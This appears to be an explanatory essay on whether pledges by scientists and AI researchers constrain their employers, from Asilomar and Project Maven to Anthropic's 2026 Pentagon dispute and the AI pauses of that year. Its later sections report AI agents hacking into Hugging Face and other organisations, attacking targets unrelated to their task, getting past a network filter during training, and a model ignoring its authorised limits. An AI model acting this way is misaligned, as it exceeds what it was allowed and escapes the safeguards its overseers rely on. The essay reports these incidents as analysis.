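He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019. That December a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

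These calls were appeals to the whole world, and He Jiankui had not signed them. Many clinics could handle embryos and CRISPR was cheap, so the signatories had no control over who might try to edit embryos. His own employer and the usual funders also had little control over him. He had been on unpaid leave from the university since February 2018, and Chinese investigators said he raised the money himself and used forged ethics documents. NIH had announced in 2015 that it would not fund the editing of human embryos, but he was working in Shenzhen and did not need its grants.

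Some critics blamed the wording of the earlier statements. A 2017 report by the American national academies said that clinical trials might be permissible under strict conditions, and He Jiankui claimed to have followed its principles. A more explicit ban might have removed that excuse, but he also disobeyed existing Chinese rules against implanting an edited embryo.

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, again including Berg, proposed that governments pledge not to allow the practice for a fixed period. China made the practice a crime in 2021. But in 2025, a few months after three gene and cell therapy associations called for a ten-year moratorium, a San Francisco company called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million from investors to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

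### Did their employers have money to lose?

The three successful agreements are poor evidence that a pledge can force an unwilling employer to change its plans. Berg, Fouchier and Adamala chose their own experiments, and none of their universities is known to have demanded the work they gave up. Grace Pierce's company, by contrast, wanted to go ahead with the drug study she refused to continue.

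The scientists' employers had something at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the pause. The patents eventually earned Stanford and the University of California about $255 million. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) predicted that the methods would have significant practical uses, although there were none yet. Universities therefore had a reason to resent anything that slowed the field.

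The recombinant DNA pause covered two types of experiment for a few months. Universities did not have to give up the technique, and the patent application went ahead. An accident could have harmed them far more through lawsuits and hostile laws, which may be why the mention of liability got people's attention at Asilomar. The flu researchers' universities depended on grants, but the government that supplied much of that money also wanted the flu research paused.

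Businesses can gain from restraint. Lanphier ran Sangamo BioSciences, which edited genes in cells that patients do not pass on to their children. He and his co-authors feared that a public outcry over edited embryos would hinder such treatments. Similarly, Ireland's July article notes that someone who co-wrote the mirror life warning had co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, research the warning did not seek to halt.

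The mirror life agreement would conflict most sharply with financial interests if a company thought it could profit from the organism itself. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reported that Glass has imagined a drug company that promises to build completely safe mirror life and keep it contained. The American funding ban would not stop that company if it used its own money.

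## Have AI researchers' refusals of military work held?

AI researchers' refusals of military work have mostly not held. Google gave up a drone contract after its staff protested in 2018, but other companies took over the work, and Google removed its ban on weapons in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It was still defending that refusal in court in November, but its executives made the decision. Employees who asked Google and OpenAI to set the same limits got less than they wanted.

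### The protest against Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven, its drone-video programme, in April 2017. Google joined as a subcontractor that September. Many of its employees learned of the contract only in early 2018, shortly before the news site Gizmodo reported it in March.

Staff then wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 3,100 employees had signed by early April and about 4,000 by mid-May. The letter was only an appeal, but Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees resigned.

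A smaller group refused work without resigning. That June, Bloomberg reported that nine engineers in Google's cloud division had declined to build an "air gap", which isolates a customer's data from other networks. Google needed the feature to compete for secret government work, but managers postponed it.

On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. According to Gizmodo, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. Her admission is better evidence that the backlash influenced the decision than most employers provide in such cases.

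Leaked emails suggest that managers feared bad publicity before any employee had protested. In September 2017 Fei-Fei Li, Google Cloud's chief scientist for AI, advised colleagues to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI" when they announced the contract. The staff's letter therefore probably worked largely by greatly increasing the publicity that managers already feared. Google had told employees that the contract was worth only about $9 million, but the emails show that managers hoped for up to $250 million a year.

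A week after Greene's announcement, Pichai published AI Principles under which Google would not build weapons, other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or surveillance technologies that violated internationally accepted norms. But Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. These commitments were narrower than the full withdrawal from the business of war that employees had wanted, and Google's management could change them.

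The principles did affect at least one later decision. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked government certifications for parts of the contract. The missing certifications might have ended the bid anyway.

### The boycott of KAIST

The researchers who boycotted the Korean institute KAIST in April 2018 asked for less and got an answer almost immediately. In February, KAIST had opened a centre for military AI with Hanwha Systems, part of a South Korean arms group that made cluster munitions. A Seoul newspaper reported that the centre would join a global race to develop autonomous weapons.

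Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, organised the boycott. He and the other signatories promised not to visit KAIST, host its researchers or join its projects until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. None of them worked for KAIST, so they had no jobs to lose there. They could put pressure on it because a university that wants an international reputation needs foreign colleagues.

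KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied within a day that the institute had no intention of developing such weapons and repeated the signatories' phrase about meaningful human control. Walsh called off the boycott on 9 April, less than a week after it began.

Shin's wording matched the demand closely, but KAIST gave up very little. The centre stayed open, and its published plans included navigation for large unmanned submarines and software to recognise and track objects. Both could be useful in a weapon, whether or not a person controlled it. Meaningful human control has no agreed definition, and the boycott gave outsiders no way to inspect the research.

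### The pledge on autonomous weapons

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a pledge for the whole field. About 2,400 individuals and 160 organisations signed at first. They declared that a machine should never decide to take a human life, and called on governments to agree on laws against lethal autonomous weapons. Until then, they pledged to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons.

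Google's AI laboratory DeepMind signed the 2018 pledge as an organisation, and its three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, signed it individually. When the founders sold the laboratory to Google in 2014, they reportedly obtained a promise that nobody would use its technology for military purposes or surveillance. But Google did not sign the pledge as a company, so DeepMind's signature did not bind the parent that owned its work.

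Signatories could also keep the pledge while doing a lot of military work. The pledge covers weapons that select and attack people without a human decision, but not software that finds targets for an officer to approve, so an engineer on Project Maven could have signed it honestly.

### How Google returned to military work

Google's withdrawal did not stop Maven. Palantir, a data analysis company that already worked for intelligence agencies, became its main software supplier, and Microsoft, Amazon and the weapons start-up Anduril took on parts of it. The Intercept reported in 2019 that one of the new contractors would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers. In February 2024 American forces used Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's main Maven contract to about $1.3 billion.

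Google resumed working for the Pentagon in stages. In December 2022, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle each won a share of the cloud contract that replaced JEDI. By 2024 Google was selling an air-gapped cloud that the government had approved for top-secret data, so the nine engineers' refusal had delayed that product by a few years at most.

DeepMind's separate position also became harder to defend after Google merged it with the company's other main AI group in 2023. The combined laboratory develops Gemini, which Google sells to customers including governments. In May 2024 about 200 people there, roughly 5 per cent of the staff, signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. Time reported that a senior manager answered at a staff meeting that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. The manager largely avoided the signatories' question about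 what Google's customers did with the technology.

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, cited global competition for leadership in AI, argued that "democracies should lead in AI development", and said companies and governments that shared democratic values should cooperate to support national security. Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but it no longer excluded any type of weapon by name.

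Hassabis had signed the 2018 pledge, but the blog post did not mention it. He told Time that April that the change partly reflected greater geopolitical uncertainty and that the world had become much more dangerous. His argument has some force, since Russia had invaded Ukraine since then and both sides were using increasingly autonomous drones. But the signatories had promised to refuse to help build autonomous weapons until there were laws against them, and there were still none. Deleting the clause removed the company rule that had made it easier for DeepMind's staff to keep their word, but it did not break the pledge, which does not forbid leaving the option open.

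The Maven protest changed Google's decision for several years, but it had no visible effect on whether the Pentagon got its software.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic accepted military work but prohibited some uses of its model, Claude, which American defence and intelligence agencies began using in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those terms when it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

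That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research. Amodei wrote that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

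The dispute then escalated quickly:

- **9 January 2026:** Defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services.
- **24 February:** Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or else use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.
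- **26 February:** Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted.
- **27 February:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company.
- **3 March:** Hegseth signed the formal designation.

Hegseth's alternatives on 24 February were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract.

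The two sides give very different accounts of what Anthropic wanted. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. Michael said in court papers that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during one operation, and that the company had offered exceptions to its limits only if officials called for permission in real time. The court found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to the operation.

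### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in late March and ruled against them on 27 August. The law before her defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and its limits on military use existed only in the contract.

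The judge also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its opinions. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

In April, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

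The law in that case is broader and covers "any person" who might disrupt or manipulate a system, as PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explained. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admitted building restrictions into Claude and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear more of them. The judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

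In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson did not think the law was aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). This seems the more natural reading of a law about supply chain security, because Anthropic had written its limits into the contract, while a saboteur hides what the product will do.

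The majority's worry has a factual basis, though. Anthropic cannot change a model that the Pentagon has already installed, but it trains each new one, and training determines what the model will refuse. PJ Media noted that, according to the record, Claude had declined some government requests about threat assessments and classified documents. Lin had looked at a similar complaint from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

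The September ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but not from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of the petition, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

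The two rulings are discouraging for other companies even if Anthropic eventually wins. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Few suppliers could take that risk and pay for months of litigation. Anthropic also had an unusual advantage, because officials still wanted its technology. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, the White House was discussing how to work with the company on its new model, Mythos.

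### What OpenAI agreed to

Hours after Hegseth cut off Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI claimed to share both of Anthropic's limits and to have added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* recounts that observers suspected the safeguards were weaker, since Hegseth had just refused the same limits from Anthropic.

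In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company published parts of the contract, which it amended within days:

| Subject | Terms published on 28 February | Changes announced on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and established safety protocols | None |
| Autonomous weapons | The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | None |
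| High-stakes decisions | The system will not make decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | None |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as consistent with existing surveillance law | No intentional domestic surveillance, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies |
| Intelligence agencies | Private information handled under existing law and for a defined foreign intelligence purpose | The Pentagon affirmed that the NSA and its other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement |

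The weapons clause is much weaker than a ban because it applies only where another rule already requires human control. The Pentagon writes many of those rules itself. Its main directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve each attack.

OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives a date for the weapons directive, in a sentence about testing, but no date for the policies that determine when human control is required.

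OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the models. It runs them in the cloud with its own safety software, and staff with security clearances monitor their use. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Running the models in the cloud would keep them out of a drone that has lost contact with its base, but a cloud model could still choose targets for a weapon that stays connected. OpenAI also says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but Anthropic could have done the same.

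The changes on 2 March improved the surveillance clause by extending it to data that the government can buy from companies without a warrant, but the clause still prohibits only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. The Intercept (2026) reported that the changes followed widespread criticism and that OpenAI's muddled statements had raised more questions about its willingness to do what the government wanted. Altman admitted that the original deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy.

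### What the staff asked for in 2026

Employees of Google and OpenAI had organised before either company's position was clear. Their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", appeared in the last days before Anthropic's deadline. In it, they asked the leaders of both companies to stand together and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

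The number of signatures grew fast. Lee (2026) gives the count for 27 February, *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) gives the count for 28 February, and TechRadar gives the last count.

| Date | Google | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 176 | 47 | 223 |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 |
| Early March | not given | not given | nearly 1,000 |

The organisers verified who signed but let them stay anonymous in public. The 573 signatories were about 0.3 per cent of Google's roughly 187,000 employees. That percentage understates their influence if many of them worked on AI, which most Google employees do not. Still, about seven times as many people had signed the Maven letter, when the company was much smaller.

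The letter was an appeal, but it resembled a conditional pledge. It said, "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The signatories hoped that each company would find it easier to refuse if it knew the other's position. They couldn't offer that assurance because only executives could commit the companies. Nobody promised to stop work if the executives gave way. Altman announced his agreement on the evening of 27 February, when the letter had just over 200 signatures.

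The letter may have contributed to OpenAI's amendment of 2 March, and the wider public reaction may have too. Many users said they were leaving ChatGPT, and Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend. The new surveillance clause addressed one of the letter's two concerns, but the weapons clause, which covered the other, did not change.

Some of the signatories' colleagues took a greater risk. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March. She said that AI had a role in national security but that surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation. OpenAI kept the agreement. Employees of both companies also supported Anthropic, a competitor, in court. The Clearinghouse lists a brief that they filed in Washington "in their personal capacities", which required nothing of their own employers.

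More than 100 Google employees who worked on AI had separately asked the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same two limits on Gemini, according to The Decoder. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position. The weapons and surveillance clauses that Google deleted in 2025 would have met much of the employees' request.

Late in April, more than 600 Google employees, many of them at DeepMind, wrote to Pichai with a broader demand, that Google refuse all classified military work. They argued that the company could not know what the military was doing with its models on a secret network, so no promise about particular uses would be reliable. This was a better argument than the one in the Maven letter because it gave a reason contractual limits might fail.

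Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon within days. The Information reported that the agreement allowed "any lawful government purpose". It reportedly included a statement that the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google said it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for those purposes. But if the report is accurate, the agreement gave Google no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions, so it included the employees' concern without a means of enforcing it.

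### Why executives gave way in 2018 but not in 2026

In 2018 Google's staff objected to one small contract that managers had tried to keep quiet. The company had no declared policy on military AI, so it could retreat without contradicting itself. By 2026 its executives had publicly argued for working with the armed forces and had deleted the weapons clause. Google had also dismissed about 50 employees in April 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. American labour law gives little protection to staff who protest about how a product is used.

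The government had also made refusing riskier. A company that turned down Maven lost a contract, but by March 2026 a company that refused the Pentagon's terms had reason to fear losing its other customers too.

Anthropic's refusal achieved what researchers could not by petition, but it is weak evidence that researchers' pledges constrain their employers. Amodei negotiated the terms and announced the decision, and no staff campaign is known to have forced him to refuse. He may have expected employees to leave if he gave in, since many had joined because of the company's stated values. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Agreement with his researchers or fear of losing them could have led him to refuse, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

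### Should engineers set limits on an elected government?

Hegseth objected that the president, whom voters had chosen, should decide how the armed forces fight, "not unelected tech executives". A more careful version of his argument is that citizens can vote out a government, Congress can forbid a use of AI or refuse to pay for it, and courts can stop illegal surveillance, but nobody can vote out Amodei. On this view, if existing law does not anticipate what AI can do, he can try to persuade Congress like anyone else. A rule that let suppliers restrict lawful operations would also apply to suppliers with other politics, such as one that opposed defending a particular ally.

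The objection is strongest when the armed forces already depend on the product, because a commander in the middle of an operation cannot easily change suppliers. Writing for a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses".

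The usual reply is that a company can refuse to sell something without setting military policy. Anthropic's limits applied only to Claude. The Pentagon could buy another model or build its own, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. Elections give a government authority over its forces, but they do not normally oblige private citizens to make whatever those forces want. Konrad Adenauer told the Göttingen physicists in 1957 that nuclear weapons were a matter of policy, not physics, but he did not claim that the physicists had to build them.

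The Pentagon's conduct weakens the objection further. According to WFMD, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. Days later, it accepted OpenAI's clause on surveillance, which also covered the use of commercially bought data. This makes it difficult for officials to argue that any written limit from a supplier is an intolerable veto, whatever uses it covers.

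The objection succeeds against a supplier that wants to approve operations one by one. If Michael's account of the negotiations is right, officials would have had to phone Anthropic for an exception during a crisis, which would have given the company a say in military decisions it had no mandate to make. A fixed limit that both sides know before the sale is different, because the armed forces can plan around it. An engineer who declines to work on a weapon has even less power over the government, because she can withdraw only her own labour and elected officials still make the decision about the weapon.

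## Have AI researchers' safety commitments changed what their companies do?

Outsiders can trace few company decisions to AI researchers' safety commitments. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave and forced the company to reinstate its chief executive, but they were not demanding safer models. In 2026, AI companies paused or delayed work several times, mostly after their own systems had broken into other organisations' computers. Employees probably helped make it acceptable for executives to discuss slowing down, but the largest employee letter did not commit anyone to stop work.

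### The threat that brought back Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, so investors could not vote it out. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign unless the directors reinstated Altman and stepped down. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that he would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

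The staff's threat to leave was credible because Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had offered them all jobs. They could leave together without losing their salaries, and the directors would have been left running an almost empty company. The board could also meet their demand in a day. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter even though he had voted to dismiss Altman.

Investors pressed for Altman's return as well, and many employees had money at stake, because a planned sale of staff shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Still, the board seems unlikely to have given way so fast if most of the staff had been content to stay. Nobody had to carry out the threat, and Altman was still chief executive three years later.

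The signatories said nothing about what their work could be used for, so the letter was not a professional pledge. Altman's dismissal was partly linked to safety concerns, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*, although a law firm cleared him after his return. If safety did play a part, the employees used their bargaining power against the people whose job was to restrain him, which may have made safety harder to enforce.

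### Promises that staff could not enforce

Four months before that crisis, OpenAI had promised to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then for research on "superalignment", meaning ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which was to do this work over four years. Both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was redistributing the work across the company.

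The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that Altman repeated the 20 per cent pledge that August. The 2023 promise had been for research on one long-term problem, but he now promised the computing power to safety work in general, which could include routine pre-release product testing. OpenAI is not known to have published figures showing whether it kept either version.

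Leike could not make the company deliver the computing power, so he could only complain or leave. Many of his colleagues left too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit terms, estimated in August 2024 that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of highly advanced AI remained. He told Fortune, according to The Decoder, that people were "individually giving up" rather than staging a coordinated protest. OpenAI carried on without them, whereas the staff who threatened to leave all at once in November 2023 had won within days. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took safety research jobs at Anthropic, so their departures may have done some good there.

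Anthropic weakened one of its own promises in February 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a company that pauses alone may lose its position to a less careful rival. But the change removes the commitment in a close race, when it mattered most and would have been hard to keep.

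Anthropic's leaders could rewrite the policy without their employees' consent. In the same week, they were refusing to drop their limits on military use, so they did not give way whenever a commitment became a burden. In both cases, the executives decided which commitments to keep.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter of 28 July 2026, was also about the problem of slowing down alone. The employees wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that governments and industry might need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down by itself, so they took their request for pacing tools to the US government rather than to their employers.

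A letter in which AI staff asked the US for a way to pace AI had 1,134 signatures on the day of publication, according to Stan (2026). A day later, Zvi put the number at 1,224 and reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, and many of the signatories were managers. Besides Amodei, The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* listed four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. An OpenAI engineer probably risked little by signing a letter that her chief scientist had signed.

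Zvi admired the letter's wording because people could sign even if they disagreed about how bad the dangers were or didn't think anyone should slow down yet. Some signatories had doubts. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. The organisers got this breadth of support by asking very little, since no company had to change anything to endorse the letter.

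Three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed claimed that nearly 400 of its employees had signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. It is unclear whether this was a separate, bolder appeal or a loose description of the OpenAI signatures on "Pacing the Frontier".

### The pauses of August

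OpenAI paused some of its work in the weeks after the letter. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, would reach the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. In *Path to Astra*, the company said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

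Staff pressure is a weak explanation for these decisions. OpenAI's agents had just hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Altman said this had forced the pause. OpenAI's safety rules were another reason to tighten controls on Astra. "Pacing the Frontier" had not asked for a pause. However, safety researchers presumably helped write the rules, so some of their influence may have come earlier and more quietly.

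Anthropic also acted after security failures. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. At the end of August it said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. An AI company can evidently postpone a model for its own reasons, even when its chief executive rejects a wider slowdown.

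### A resignation and an essay

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The message was familiar to his colleagues, one of whom wrote that he "took the group chat public", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Six of the dozen AI company employees who spoke to the newspaper said some workers were now urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards.

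Some employees had also begun to organise. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff started as an informal side project to create stronger safeguards and help workers act collectively. Workers could eventually use it to make a real threat to refuse work, but they are not known to have done so.

On 12 September, days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. He said he had been convinced by two things. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of agents at OpenAI had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws might be able to take over the entire internet.

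Amodei did not give pressure from his staff as a reason, but he linked to the employees' letter and borrowed its phrase "pacing the frontier". He probably did not work out his plan in the few days after Coxon resigned, though he may have published it sooner because of the uproar.

Altman agreed with him at once. He wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions we've had at OpenAI in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He had told a staff meeting that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival companies, two people who attended told The Irish Times. Executives were talking to employees about slowing down before any regulator required it. Staff may have kept the discussion going, but the Hugging Face breach would have prompted it anyway.

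Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, to check whether it followed its own safety practices. This was the only one of his three proposed steps that he committed Anthropic to taking on its own. The other two were for companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and limits, and for those countries' governments to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Two people told The Irish Times that companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to slow down.

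The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" got a small part of what they wanted from Washington that month. The White House arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei (2026) applauded it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The hotline could help both countries respond to an accident, but it is not a tool for controlling the speed of AI development.

### OpenAI stops again

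On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and, by 25 September, had paused most other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to this incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In either case, a security failure was again the most likely cause of the pause.

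A few days later the press reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU attributed the decision to safety concerns raised by the company's researchers. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

The best evidence from 2026 that researchers changed a company's decision about a model comes from OpenAI, which held back a model after its researchers found that it ignored its limits. The researchers reported these test results to the people in charge as part of their ordinary work, and no pledge is known to have been involved. OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons not to release the model, because it was under intense scrutiny after a summer of break-ins and was planning to list on the stock market.

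### The three dismissed researchers

Around 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On 8 October they published a letter to the company's safety leadership, saying that the dismissals were discouraging colleagues from speaking openly and that OpenAI might use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with outside evaluators.

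The researchers say that OpenAI punished them for putting safety first. Balesni wrote that he was told in his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property, and according to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and had investigated the hack. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported Korbak's reply that talking to METR was his job.

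OpenAI answered that all three fired safety researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said that they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that a public exchange would not be productive.

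Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled or who received it, and under at-will employment it does not have to. A company with valuable secrets needs some rules about what its staff tell outsiders, and the researchers may have broken them in good faith. But an employer could also use the same rules as a pretext to stop awkward conversations with evaluators. Even if the dismissals were justified, they give other employees reason to be more careful when they talk to METR.

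OpenAI's leaders publicly answered the letter's main requests. They said they were committed to outside assessors and agreed that the industry should preserve "monitorability", meaning people's ability to follow what a model is doing and why. But they said they were already finalising contracts with assessors, so the letter probably did not prompt those contracts.

### Are the evaluators in place?

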